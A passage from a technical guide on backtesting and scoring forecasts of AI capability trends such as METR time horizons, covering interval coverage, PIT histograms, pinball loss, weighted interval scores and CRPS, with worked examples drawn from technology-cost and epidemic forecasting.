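A damped trend assumes that growth gradually fades, and exponential smoothing averages past scores with more weight on recent ones. ARIMA is a family of classical statistical models, and Chronos-2 is a neural network trained on many time series. Chronos-2's yearly error is 37% lower than that of the historical mean but only 3% lower than that of repeating the last score, and on LiveCodeBench it is slightly worse than repeating the last score. Reporting only the comparison with the historical mean would make Chronos-2 look far more useful at yearly resolution than it is.

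On yearly data, the trend line has 38% more error than repeating the last score, but it has less error on the monthly series. One month's score depends on fewer questions and is probably noisier, so methods that draw on several months have an advantage. These results don't carry over directly to METR's series. In Thomas and colleagues' series, a fixed model's score on new questions moves by a few points a year in either direction, so growth can easily be smaller than its standard error and repeating the last value is a demanding benchmark. It is an easy benchmark for METR's series, because the best time horizon comes from a succession of new models and grew more than fivefold in nine months of the running example.

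Thomas and colleagues also found that a lower error doesn't guarantee better decisions. On monthly data, repeating the last score had about 20% less error than the historical mean but was worse at picking which model would do best the next month. Much of its advantage came from reducing errors common to all 19 models, such as those caused by a month of unusually hard questions, which don't affect the ranking. After the researchers removed the common errors, the advantage fell to 3.3%, and Chronos-2's fell from 38% to 23%. Someone who backtests forecasts to choose between AI models should therefore score the differences between models as well as each model's level.

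## Whether prediction intervals contain the outcome as often as they claim

About 80% of a forecaster's 80% intervals should contain the outcome. Coverage is the share that do. A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies at every level, so that 95% intervals contain about 95% of outcomes and about half of outcomes fall below the median forecast. Sharpness is how narrow the predictive distributions are. It depends only on the forecasts, so very sharp forecasts can still miss nearly every outcome.

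The lognormal forecast for Claude Opus 4.5 has a 68% interval of 75 to 300 minutes, an 80% interval of 62 to 365 and a 95% interval of 39 to 584. The outcome, 320 minutes, is outside the 68% interval and inside the other two. This one result is almost no evidence about calibration, which takes many forecasts to measure.

### Uncertainty about the trend and uncertainty about the next outcome

A confidence interval describes uncertainty about a fixed quantity, such as the slope of a trend line. A prediction interval is meant to contain a new outcome, so it must also allow for shocks that push the outcome off the trend. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time is a confidence interval, so the range it implies for Claude Opus 4.5, 132 to 188 minutes, should not be expected to contain the outcome 95% of the time.

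Farmer and Lafond's formula for the variance of forecast errors is K²(τ + τ²/m), where K is the volatility, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. A confidence interval for the trend reflects only the τ²/m term. If K is known, a 95% band based on that term alone contains the outcome one year ahead 58% of the time when m is 5, 37% when m is 16 and 15% when m is 100. More data makes this band worse as a prediction interval because the band narrows as the trend estimate improves, while next year's shock stays the same size.

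### Checking every level at once

A backtester could count hits for the 50% intervals, then the 80% intervals, then the 95% intervals. The probability integral transform (PIT) replaces these separate counts. It is the probability that the forecast gave to outcomes at or below the one observed:

PIT = F(y),

where F is the cumulative distribution of the forecast and y is the outcome. For Claude Opus 4.5, the forecast put 86% of its probability at or below 320 minutes, so the PIT is 0.86.

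If the forecasts are calibrated and the outcomes are continuous, PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For example, F(Y) is below 0.3 exactly when the outcome is below the forecast's 30th percentile, which should happen 30% of the time. A central 80% interval contains the outcome when the PIT is between 0.1 and 0.9, and other levels work the same way.

A histogram of the values also shows what went wrong. If the intervals are too narrow, too many outcomes land in the tails and the histogram is U-shaped. If they are too wide, it has a hump in the middle. If the forecasts are too low, the values pile up near 1.

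### Farmer and Lafond's test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond collected cost histories for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs fell at a statistically significant rate over the whole series. The 13 they dropped include crude oil and nuclear power. No one forecasting from an early origin could have made that selection, so the results apply to technologies that turned out to keep improving.

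At each origin, they estimated the volatility as the standard deviation of the same five yearly changes in log cost they used to estimate the growth rate. Pairing every possible origin with every later year gives (T − 5)(T − 6)/2 forecasts for a series of T years, and 8,212 across all 53 series. Limiting the lead time to 20 years, a cutoff they call somewhat arbitrary, leaves 6,391 forecasts.

Long series contribute far more forecasts than short ones. By the same count, the 79-year series for US milk supplies 1,270 of the 6,391, about a fifth. Farmer and Lafond report that giving each technology equal weight doesn't change the results qualitatively.

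To pool errors from milk and memory chips, they needed a common scale. Dividing each error by the estimated volatility K̂ gives the normalised error. Its expected square is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

The second factor is the earlier variance formula. The first accounts for K̂ being an estimate. When five yearly changes happen to be similar, K̂ is too small and the normalised error becomes very large. With m = 5 the first factor is 2, so at a lead time of five years the expected squared normalised error is 20 instead of 10. The formula holds only when m is greater than 3.

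Dividing the normalised error by √(τ + τ²/m) also removes the effect of lead time. The result follows a Student t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom for every technology and lead time. With four degrees of freedom, 95% of values fall within ±2.78, compared with ±1.96 for a normal distribution.

The actual squared errors were about twice as large as this theory predicts. Farmer and Lafond attributed the excess to autocorrelated shocks, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tends to follow another. In their extended model, each year's change is

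growth rate + v(t) + θ × v(t−1),

where v(t) is a fresh shock and θ is the part of it that carries over to the next year. They kept the same forecasts and changed only the spread, replacing τ + τ²/m with

[−2θ + (1 + 2(m−1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)] / (1 + θ²).

For a forecast five years ahead with m = 5, a θ of 0.63 raises this quantity from 10 to about 16.3, which widens the intervals by 28%.

Their series were too short to estimate θ separately for each technology, so they used one value for all. The value that best matched the size of the forecast errors was 0.63, while the average of the estimates from the individual series was only 0.25.

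### How well the pooled errors fit

With θ = 0.63, the predicted mean squared error was close to the actual one at nearly every lead time from 1 to 20 years. At one and two years, the actual errors were larger than predicted, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Farmer and Lafond then compared the distribution of the pooled errors with the Student t. Because the forecasts overlap, a standard test would have overstated the evidence, so they simulated 10,000 copies of the whole dataset, ran the same backtest on each and recorded how far the errors deviated from the theoretical curve. By three measures of distance, between 16% and 21% of the simulated datasets deviated further than the real one. With θ = 0.25, only 0.1% to 1.1% did, so they rejected that value, and θ = 0 even more strongly.

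At long lead times, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, so the errors were not centred on zero. Up to 11 years ahead, this bias could have been due to chance. Beyond that, there was evidence that it was real, although few series are long enough to test it.

This is unusually good evidence that a simple trend model can produce roughly the right spread. But 0.63 was fitted to the same errors it is used to explain, so the test is partly circular. Farmer and Lafond reply that a single value had to fit all 20 lead times, which was far from guaranteed. The gap between 0.63 and 0.25 is more troubling. The larger value may also reflect something the model leaves out, such as changes in the growth rate. A forecaster can still use the wider intervals, but they are based more on experience with 53 technologies than on a correct model of any one of them.

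*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* repeated the exercise on 51 of the technologies to compare Moore's law with Wright's law. It dropped DNA sequencing, which had no production data, and electric ranges, whose production didn't grow. The Wright's law forecasts used actual future production, which a real forecaster wouldn't know. Even so, PIT histograms confirmed that these forecasts were only slightly better than those from Moore's law.

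The carry-over parameter was again the weak point. Tuning it to the errors gave about 0.4, but the value changed with the number of years used for fitting, which the paper takes as a sign that the model is wrong in some respect. The paper settled on 0.19, the average from the individual series, and found the errors compatible with Wright's law. To forecast solar panel prices, it used a value of 0.23 in the Moore's law model, close to the 0.25 that the earlier test had rejected. Over long lead times and with plenty of data, intervals based on 0.63 are about 15% wider than those based on 0.23.

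### The cost of ignoring parameter uncertainty

Forecasters often compute an interval as if the estimated growth rate and the estimated volatility, K̂, were the true ones. For a random walk, the 95% interval at lead time τ is then the forecast ± 1.96 × K̂ × √τ.

Suppose the shocks are independent, the forecaster has five observed changes and the lead time is five steps. The interval extends 1.96 × √5 = 4.38 times K̂ on each side. The real error is K̂ × √(5 + 25/5) = 3.16 K̂ times a variable that follows a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom. The interval therefore contains the outcome whenever that variable is within

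4.38 / 3.16 = 1.39

of zero. A Student t with four degrees of freedom is that close to zero 76% of the time. An interval that really covered 95% would extend 2.78 × 3.16 = 8.78 times K̂ on each side, twice as far.

The next table shows how the loss grows with lead time. In the middle column, the forecaster knows the volatility and ignores only the uncertainty in the growth rate. In the last column, the forecaster ignores the uncertainty in both.

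| Lead time (steps) | Actual coverage, volatility known | Actual coverage, volatility estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 85% |
| 5 | 83% | 76% |
| 10 | 74% | 68% |
| 20 | 62% | 57% |

More data raises coverage considerably. With 16 changes instead of five, the nominal 95% interval at five steps contains the outcome about 89% of the time. Autocorrelated shocks lower coverage. With five changes and θ = 0.63, coverage is about 66% under Farmer and Lafond's approximate formula.

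According to *A Justification of Conditional Confidence Intervals* (2017), textbooks typically ignore the uncertainty in estimated parameters when constructing prediction intervals, so in finite samples the intervals typically contain the outcome less often than their stated probability. Farmer and Lafond report that several studies found intervals too narrow when forecasters based them on the model's errors on the data used to fit it. Those errors are usually smaller than errors on new data, because the fitting procedure minimises them.

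### Intervals in forecasting competitions and other fields

The M-competitions, in which researchers forecast thousands of business and economic series, provide a broader check. Entrants in the M3 competition didn't submit intervals, so the evidence comes from methods applied to its data afterward. *Local and Global Trend Bayesian Exponential Smoothing Models* (2023) examined 3,003 M3 series and confirmed that intervals from ARIMA and exponential smoothing are too narrow. Intervals from the Bayesian method it proposes also tend to be too narrow.

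Ebrahim and colleagues tested 80% prediction intervals on 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition, over its official 18-month test period. For ten of their 14 model configurations, the intervals contained the outcome less than 80% of the time, though most of these fell short by only a few points. Coverage ranged from 72% for Theta, the simple method that won the M3 competition, to 81% for a neural network. The series had a median of 281 months of history, so parameter uncertainty mattered much less than it would for a short AI series.

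Coverage usually falls as the lead time grows. On simulated series, ARIMA's 80% intervals covered 76% of outcomes over the first 12 steps and 72% over steps 25 to 48. Those of TimesFM-3, a neural network that Google trained on many time series, covered 79% and 76%.

Coverage declines more steeply if the model wrongly treats lasting shocks as temporary noise. *Lead-Time Simple Exponential Smoothing as a Configurable, Uncertainty-Aware Framework for Adaptive Radiotherapy* (2026) tested a simple benchmark that forecasts a patient's future measurements as the mean of all past ones and bases its interval width on the past scatter around that mean. The nominal 95% intervals covered about 75% of outcomes five steps ahead and 39% at 20 steps. A fitted trend line with a band of constant width would lose coverage in the same way if the series were a random walk.

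### How little a few hits prove

Suppose 8 of a forecaster's 10 80% prediction intervals contained the outcome. If the outcomes are independent, a 95% confidence interval for the true coverage runs from 44% to 97%. A forecaster whose intervals really cover only half of all outcomes would get 8 or more out of 10 about 5% of the time. With 100 independent outcomes, the standard error of a measured 80% coverage is four percentage points, and reducing it to one point takes 1,600 outcomes.

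*Sequential Bayesian analysis of time-varying transmission in stratified epidemic renewal models* (2026) reports coverage for forecasts of an epidemic over the 14 days after a single origin. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the outcome on 79% of days in two age groups (three misses each), 86% in a third (two misses) and 93% in a fourth (one miss). The paper notes that one or two misses change the estimate a lot.

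The 14 days are also not independent, because an unexpected early rise in infections affects all the later days. Farmer and Lafond's 6,391 forecasts are not independent either, because they come from 53 series that contain only about 950 yearly changes in cost. One unusual year in the middle of a long series affects the outcome of 210 forecasts, so it can cause many misses at once.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* shows the effect of overlapping forecasts with two simulations. The first made 198,000 overlapping forecasts from 200 artificial technologies with 50 years of data each. The PIT values were visibly uneven, even when the forecaster knew the true volatility. The second made one forecast from each of 198,000 separate seven-year series, and the PIT values looked like independent draws.

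The running example shows the same problem on a small scale. We again assume that the spread grows with the square root of the lead time and reaches one doubling after 273 days. The middle column of the next table gives the PIT values for forecasts made on 24 February 2025. The last column restarts the forecast from each new model's measured time horizon, with the same 207-day doubling time, so that no two forecasts cover the same days.

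| AI model | PIT, forecast from February 2025 | PIT, forecast from previous release |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.86 | 0.53 |

In the middle column, all three values are high and only one of the three 80% intervals contains the outcome. The high values mostly reflect the jump to o3, which counts again at each later date and makes the method appear to keep failing. In the last column, that jump is the only surprise, and the two outcomes after it are ordinary.

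Restarting the forecast gives clearer evidence about the one-step spread but hides errors in the growth rate, which build up only over longer lead times. A backtester who needs long-range forecasts has to keep the overlapping ones and compare them with simulated copies of the backtest, as Farmer and Lafond did.

### Coverage of published AI forecasts

A search of recent preprints found none that measured how often published intervals for AI trends contained the outcome. METR's series has been public only since March 2025, and most intervals that accompany it describe the slope or one model's measured value, rather than predicting the value for a future model. Even a forecaster who had published prediction intervals from the start would have only a few independent outcomes to check them against by now.

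Without a track record, a forecaster can estimate the spread from other technologies. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies are also more volatile. If g is the yearly improvement in natural logs and K is the volatility, a straight-line fit gives K = 0.02 + 0.76g, and a fit on log scales gives K = 0.51 × g^0.72. A doubling time of 207 days corresponds to g = 1.22, so the two fits imply spreads of 1.2 and 0.7 doublings at 273 days. The spread assumed for Claude Opus 4.5, one doubling, lies between them.

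The agreement is encouraging, but only one of the two fits gives an 80% interval that contains the outcome of 320 minutes. The wider spread gives 52 to 429 minutes, and the narrower one gives 78 to 287. Both fits are extrapolated beyond their data, in which the fastest technology, DNA sequencing, had a g of 0.84. Both were also estimated from costs, and there is no strong reason to expect time horizons to follow the same relationship. The intervals allow only for uncertainty in future progress, and accounting for measurement error in the outcomes would widen them.

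### What a good coverage figure can hide

A forecaster could give an interval from one second to a thousand years for four out of every five AI models and an interval one second wide for the fifth. The intervals would contain the outcome almost exactly 80% of the time, but none of them would be useful.

Intervals with the same coverage can differ in quality. In Ebrahim and colleagues' M4 test, 80% intervals covered 78% of outcomes both for the neural network Chronos-2 and for a method that repeats the value from a year earlier. But the repeated values had a worse interval score, which penalises both width and misses: 6.6, compared with 4.5 for Chronos-2 (lower is better). On simulated series with a sudden jump in level, the classical methods' 80% intervals covered 97% or more of outcomes, because the jump inflated their estimates of volatility. TimesFM-3's intervals covered 83% to 89% and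 were about half as wide. A forecaster who fits a random walk to AI data that includes one large jump could end up with intervals that are much too wide for years afterward.

Changing a setting can also improve coverage without improving the forecast. The radiotherapy paper tested a parameter that makes forecasts follow recent data more closely. Increasing it raised coverage but also widened the intervals, so the higher coverage alone does not show that the forecasts tracked the data better.

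Average coverage across many series can hide poor coverage on individual ones. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) forecast birth rates for many populations, and its 95% intervals contained close to 95% of observations on average. But they contained every observation in 57% of populations and fewer than 80% of observations in 6%. In Ebrahim and colleagues' simulations, TimesFM-3's 80% intervals averaged 80% to 83% coverage, but coverage in individual scenarios ranged from 58% to 92%. Pooled PIT values have the same limitation. Farmer and Lafond used one θ for every technology, though they think it probably varies, so their model could fit well overall even if its intervals were too narrow for some technologies and too wide for others.

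Coverage also doesn't distinguish outcomes above the interval from outcomes below it. An 80% interval should have about 10% of outcomes on each side, but its coverage can be 80% even when every miss is on the same side. For a government preparing for new AI capabilities, the misses above the interval are probably the ones that matter. A backtester can count misses above and below separately or look for a slope in the PIT histogram.

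A forecast can be calibrated at every level and still be uninformative. Suppose growth is fast in half of all years and slow in the other half. A forecaster who always gives equal weight to both is calibrated, and so is one who can tell in advance which kind of year is coming. Both have flat PIT histograms, but the second forecaster's distributions are much narrower. Among calibrated forecasters, the sharper one is better. It is harder to compare a slightly overconfident forecaster who gives narrow intervals with a calibrated one who gives wide intervals. Ranking those two requires a score that penalizes both width and misses.

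## Scoring quantiles and intervals

Forecasters often publish only a few quantiles of a trend forecast, such as the median and the ends of an 80% range. A backtester can score each quantile with the pinball loss. The losses at the two ends of an interval combine into the interval score.

### Pinball loss

If a forecaster reports q as the quantile at probability level τ and the outcome is y, the pinball loss is

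- τ × (y − q) if the outcome is at or above q
- (1 − τ) × (q − y) if the outcome is below q.

A plot of the loss against the outcome is V-shaped, with its point at q and one side steeper than the other. For a 90% quantile, the loss is 0.9 for each unit the reported value is too low and 0.1 for each unit it is too high. For a 10% quantile, these weights are reversed. *Automobile demand forecasting* (2025) notes that the loss penalises overestimation more at low quantiles and underestimation more at high ones.

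The tilt makes the stated quantile the best report. Suppose the forecaster raises q by a tiny amount δ. The loss rises by (1 − τ)δ if the outcome is below q, which has probability F(q), and falls by τδ otherwise. The expected change is

δ × [(1 − τ)F(q) − τ(1 − F(q))] = δ × [F(q) − τ].

Raising the reported value therefore lowers the expected loss until a fraction τ of the probability lies below that value, and increases the loss after that. With τ = ½, this is the earlier argument that the median minimizes expected absolute error.

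A planner can use the same calculation to decide how far to prepare when one kind of error is worse than the other. Suppose a government is designing safeguards for AI models up to some time horizon, and each doubling by which it prepares too little is nine times as bad as each doubling by which it prepares too much. Its best plan is to prepare for the 90% quantile, which is 365 minutes in the running forecast for Claude Opus 4.5. If preparing too little were only three times as bad, the best plan would be to prepare for the 75% quantile, which is 239 minutes.

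On the log scale, the running forecast's 10% and 90% quantiles are 1.28 doublings below and above its median, and the outcome is 1.09 doublings above the median.

| Quantile | Position (doublings) | Distance to outcome | Cost per doubling | Pinball loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.28 | 2.37 | 0.1 | 0.237 |
| 50% | 0 | 1.09 | 0.5 | 0.547 |
| 90% | +1.28 | 0.19 | 0.1 | 0.019 |

The 90% quantile has the smallest loss because it was only slightly too high, and overestimates are penalized lightly at that level. Some software doubles all these values. *Scoring rules in scoringutils* (Bosse, 2025) documents an R package that includes a factor of 2, which makes the loss at the median equal to the absolute error.

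### The interval score

Let l and u be the ends of an interval, and let α be one minus its stated probability, so α = 0.2 for an 80% interval. The interval score is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval).

The ends of a central interval, l and u, are the quantiles at α/2 and 1 − α/2, and the interval score is 2/α times the sum of their pinball losses. If the outcome y is inside the interval, the losses are (α/2)(y − l) and (α/2)(u − y), which add up to (α/2)(u − l). Multiplying by 2/α gives the width, u − l. If y is above u, the losses are (α/2)(y − l) and (1 − α/2)(y − u), which add up to (α/2)(u − l) + (y − u). Multiplying by 2/α gives the width plus the penalty, (2/α)(y − u). By the same steps, the penalty when y is below l is (2/α)(l − y).

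For Claude Opus 4.5, the outcome is inside the 80% interval, so the score is the interval's width, 2.56 doublings. The pinball losses give the same score, since 10 × (0.237 + 0.019) = 2.56.

A forecaster can always raise coverage by widening the intervals, but this soon worsens the interval score. Moving the upper end of an 80% interval up by δ adds δ to the width and removes 10δ of penalty if the outcome is above it. This improves the expected score only while the chance of an outcome above the interval is more than 10%. For a forecaster whose belief has a standard deviation of one doubling, the interval that matches that belief, ±1.28, has an expected score of 3.51, compared with 4.17 for ±2 and 4.96 for ±0.5. The earlier interval from one second to a thousand years is about 35 doublings wide and would score about 35.

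An overconfident forecaster can also score better than a calibrated one who has less information. Suppose the first forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of one doubling, but the forecaster states 0.8, so the 80% intervals cover only 69% of outcomes. The second forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 1.25 doublings, and the forecaster states this correctly. Their expected scores are 3.64 and 4.39, where lower is better. The first forecaster's expected score would have been 3.51 with the correct standard deviation.

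### The weighted interval score

A forecast with a median m and several intervals needs one total. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub asked teams for a median and 11 central intervals, from 10% to 98%. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, set out how to score them with the weighted interval score (WIS). For K intervals it is

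WIS = [½ × |y − m| + Σ (α/2) × (interval score at α)] / (K + ½),

where the sum runs over the intervals. The weight α/2 cancels the factor 2/α in the penalty, so a miss counts one for one at every level. The WIS is also twice the average pinball loss over the median and all the interval ends.

For the running forecast, with a median and one interval, the WIS is (0.547 + 0.256)/1.5 = 0.54 doublings. Of this, 0.17 comes from the interval's width (dispersion) and 0.36 from the outcome's distance above the median (underprediction). The third component, overprediction, is zero. A backtester who averages each component over many forecasts can see whether a method scores poorly because its intervals are wide or because it misses in one direction.

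Bracher and colleagues applied the split to two models' one-week-ahead forecasts of US flu activity in 2016/17. The models' intervals were about equally wide, but the 80% intervals of SARIMA, a seasonal version of ARIMA, covered 88% of outcomes, while those of KCDE, a method that estimates the distribution from similar past weeks, covered all of them. SARIMA had the worse average WIS, 0.35 percentage points against KCDE's 0.25, because it received larger penalties for its misses. Coverage alone would favor SARIMA, since 88% is closer to 80%.

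The names for the parts of the weighted interval score (WIS) vary between sources, so they need checking before anyone compares two papers. When an outcome falls below the interval, Bosse's package labels the penalty overprediction, because the forecast was too high. *EpiFlow* (2026), which calls the WIS the de facto standard for probabilistic forecasts in epidemiology, labels the same penalty underprediction.

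When a forecast gives only a median, the WIS equals the absolute error. With many evenly spaced levels, it approaches the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends absolute error to whole distributions. The WIS is proper for any set of non-negative weights, so an evaluator can put more weight on the levels that matter most.

### How M4 and M5 scaled their scores

The M4 forecasting competition, held in 2018, gave a prize for prediction intervals. Its scoring rule, described by Hyndman (2017) in *M4 Forecasting Competition update*, averages the interval scores of 95% intervals and then scales the average. With α = 0.05, each unit by which an outcome falls outside its interval adds 40 to the interval score. *Multivariate Quantile Function Forecaster* (2022) defines the divisor of this mean scaled interval score as the average past error of the seasonal naive forecast. The organisers'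 page, MOFC's *M4 competition*, reports how far each method's coverage was from 95%.

M5's entrants instead forecast quantiles of 42,840 series of Walmart's unit sales, at nine levels from 0.5% to 99.5%, according to *The M5 uncertainty competition*. These are the median and the ends of the 50%, 67%, 95% and 99% intervals. The score, as given in *Scalable Probabilistic Forecasting in Retail with Gradient Boosted Trees* (2023), divides each series' average pinball loss by the same divisor as MASE, computed from the first sale up to the forecast origin. It then averages over the nine levels and takes a weighted average over the series.

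Both divisors have the same weakness as MASE on a growing series. The running forecast's 95% interval is 545 minutes wide, and scoring it in minutes with the ten-model history assumed earlier gives a scaled score of about 82. Scoring a single series in doublings makes the division unnecessary.

M5's equal weights also give the extreme quantiles little influence. If the forecaster's belief is normal and correct, the ends of the 95% and 99% intervals make up four of the nine quantile levels but only about 9% of the expected loss. A method could therefore badly misjudge the chance of an extreme outcome with little effect on its score. M4's score, by contrast, depends only on the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles. For AI forecasts used to prepare for fast progress, it is safer to report the loss at the upper quantiles separately.

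### Minutes or doublings

Taking logs preserves order, so every quantile, like the median, stays the same quantile on the log scale. A forecaster who reports honest quantiles therefore minimises expected pinball loss whether it is measured in minutes or in doublings. The two scales penalise each miss differently, so the choice between them matters when forecasts are imperfect.

For example, suppose two forecasters both give a median of 150 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Forecaster A's 80% interval extends by a factor of 4/3 on either side of the median, and Forecaster B's extends by a factor of 10. The outcome is 320 minutes.

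| Forecaster | 80% interval (minutes) | Interval score in minutes | Interval score in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 112.5 to 200 | 87.5 + 10 × 120 = 1,288 | 0.83 + 10 × 0.68 = 7.6 |
| B | 15 to 1,500 | 1,485 | 6.6 |

A scores better in minutes, but B scores better in doublings. B's interval extends equally far above and below the median in doublings, but 1,350 of its 1,485 minutes lie above the median, so a score in minutes penalises the upper end heavily. Such a score tends to favour intervals whose upper end is too low over ones whose upper end is too high, even though neither is the best report.

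*Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) compared the original and log scales on forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths from seven models in 32 locations. The models' ranking on any one target was mostly the same on both scales, so a reversal like the one above is probably uncommon in these forecasts. Rankings by average score changed considerably. In the original units, scores were about seven times as high when the median forecast was ten times as high, so large countries and peaks dominated the averages. Errors in those units came mainly from forecasting further increases when numbers were already falling, while missing the start of an upswing mattered more on the log scale. The Hub's combined forecast was the best on both scales.

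Bracher and colleagues argue for scoring in the original units because forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur should be penalized more than forecasting 2 when 4 occur. That argument is sound for hospital planning, where the number of beds matters. For a backtest of how fast AI time horizons grow, doublings are the better default unit because they measure errors in the growth itself. Bosse and colleagues recommend scores on the log scale as a complement to scores in the original units.

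The evaluator must take logs of the forecasts and outcomes before computing the WIS. If the evaluator computes the WIS in minutes and then takes its log, the result is no longer proper. In a simulation by Bosse and colleagues, overconfident models did best on this measure. The log shrinks large penalties most, so rare but severe misses no longer outweigh the reward for narrow intervals.

### Missing levels, crossed quantiles and unexplained ranges

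Published forecasts seldom give the same set of quantile levels, and the WIS depends on which levels it includes. For the same outcome, the running forecast has a WIS of 1.09 doublings with the median alone, 0.54 with the median and the 80% interval, and 0.59 with the Forecast Hub's full set of 23 quantiles. The CRPS of the whole distribution is 0.67.

*A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* compared the absolute errors of models that gave only a single number with the weighted interval scores (WIS) of the other models. The two measures have the same units, and a single number is equivalent to a distribution with no spread. But in an AI backtest, a forecaster who held a sensible distribution and published only its median would be scored as if certain. It is fairer to compare forecasters only on the quantile levels they all gave, even if that leaves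 just the median.

Filling in a missing quantile level requires assuming a shape for the distribution. To get an 80% interval from a median and a 50% interval, a forecaster would multiply the interval's width on the log scale by 1.9 if the belief is lognormal, but by 2.07 if the logs follow a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom. The difference grows farther into the tails. Pinball loss at the published levels doesn't require this assumption.

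Quantiles can also cross, meaning that a lower level has a higher value. This can happen when a method fits each quantile separately. Suppose a forecast has a median of 150 minutes and a 90% quantile of 120. No distribution has those quantiles, yet the pinball loss still returns a number for each. Swapping them reduces the total loss whatever the outcome. For levels τ₁ < τ₂ with crossed values q₁ > q₂, the reduction is

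(τ₂ − τ₁) × (q₁ − q₂),

or 0.4 × 30 = 12 minutes in the example. A backtester can therefore sort the quantiles before scoring without harming anyone, but should say so, because the sorted forecast is better than the one the forecaster published.

The ends of an "80% range" may not be the 10% and 90% quantiles, though Bosse's package treats them as such. Bracher and colleagues restrict their method to central intervals because scoring other kinds is conceptually difficult. A forecaster might instead report the shortest range that holds 80% of the probability. For the running forecast, that range is 31 to 277 minutes, with ends at roughly the 1% and 81% quantiles. The outcome of 320 minutes is inside the central interval but outside the shortest range. Scoring the shortest range as if it were central gives 5.2 doublings, compared with 2.56 for the central interval, although both come from the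 same belief.

If a forecast includes a median, its position can help show whether the interval is central. A median of 150, for example, is 2.27 doublings above the lower end of that range and only 0.88 below the upper end. This asymmetry may mean the interval isn't central, or that the forecaster thinks a slowdown is more likely than an acceleration. If the backtester can't ask the forecaster, they can score the range under both readings and check whether the ranking changes.

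## Scoring whole distributions

Most trend models produce a full predictive distribution, and scoring only its median or a few quantiles ignores the rest. Two rules score the distribution itself. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures how far the distribution lies from the outcome, in the units of the data. The log score depends only on the probability density the forecast gave to the outcome. Both are proper, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. When an overconfident forecast is wrong, the log score penalizes it much more heavily than CRPS does.

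### Squared gaps at every threshold

Every predictive distribution contains a yes-or-no forecast for each threshold x, because its cumulative curve F gives the probability F(x) that the outcome will be at or below x. Once the outcome y is known, the right answer is 1 if y is at or below x and 0 otherwise. The CRPS squares the gap between the forecast and the right answer and adds up the squared gaps over all thresholds:

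CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx.

The running forecast for Claude Opus 4.5, with its median of 150 minutes and spread of one doubling, gives an 84% chance of a time horizon of 300 minutes or less. The outcome was 320 minutes, so the correct probability at that threshold is 0 and the squared gap is 0.84², or 0.71. At 365 minutes, the forecast probability is 90% and the correct probability is 1, so the squared gap is 0.01. For a yes-or-no event, this squared gap is the Brier score, and Bosse describes the CRPS as an integral of Brier scores.

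To see that the CRPS is proper, suppose the outcome really follows a distribution G. At threshold x the right answer is 1 with probability G(x), so the expected squared gap is

(F(x) − G(x))² + G(x)(1 − G(x)).

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero at every threshold only if F equals G.

### Distances between random draws

If the forecast has a finite mean, the CRPS also equals

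E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent random draws from the forecast. To check this, write I for 1[x ≥ y]. The distance between two numbers is the length of the stretch of thresholds that separates them, which gives E|X − y| = ∫ (F + I − 2FI) dx and ½ E|X − X′| = ∫ F(1 − F) dx. Subtracting the second integral from the first leaves ∫ (F² − 2FI + I) dx, which is the integral of (F − I)² because I² = I.

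The first term is the average distance from the forecast to the outcome. The second is a credit for stating a spread. Without the credit, forecasters would get the best expected score by putting all their probability on the median.

A single-number forecast has no spread, so its credit is zero and its CRPS is the absolute error. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) therefore describes the CRPS as a generalisation of absolute error. Measured in doublings, the running forecast has an average distance of 1.23 and a credit of 0.56, so its CRPS is 1.23 − 0.56 = 0.67. Its median alone would score 1.09.

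Many models have no formula for F. They simulate thousands of possible futures, and the forecast is the resulting list of draws. Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2017), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, describe an R package that estimates the CRPS from m draws as

(1/m) Σ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2m²)) Σ Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

For example, draws of 75, 150 and 300 minutes are 2.09, 1.09 and 0.09 doublings below the outcome, an average of 1.09. The distances between the draws are 1, 1 and 2 doublings. The double sum counts each pair twice, so it comes to 8, and dividing by 18 gives a credit of 0.44. Subtracting the credit from the average gives an estimated CRPS of 0.65 doublings.

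With a thousand draws the double sum has a million terms, so the package sorts the draws and uses a much faster equivalent formula. The double sum also pairs each draw with itself, at a distance of zero, which makes the credit slightly too small. In the running example this adds about 0.06 doublings to the score with ten draws and almost nothing with a thousand.

### How the two scores penalise overconfidence

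The log score is −ln f(y), where f is the density of the forecast. Lower is better, and with natural logs the unit is the nat. For a forecast that is normal on the log scale, with spread s and log error e, it equals

½ ln(2πs²) + e²/(2s²).

The next table gives the scores of three forecasts for Claude Opus 4.5, each with a median of 150 minutes. All quantities except the log score are in doublings.

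| Stated spread | Average distance to outcome | Credit for spread | CRPS | Log score (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.23 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 1.52 |
| 0.3 | 1.09 | 0.17 | 0.92 | 6.35 |
| 0 (median only) | 1.09 | 0 | 1.09 | infinite |

Narrowing the spread from 1 to 0.3 raises the CRPS by 38%. It raises the log score by 4.8 nats, so the density at the outcome was about 126 times as high under the wider forecast. As the spread shrinks toward zero, the CRPS approaches the absolute error of the median, while the log score rises without limit.

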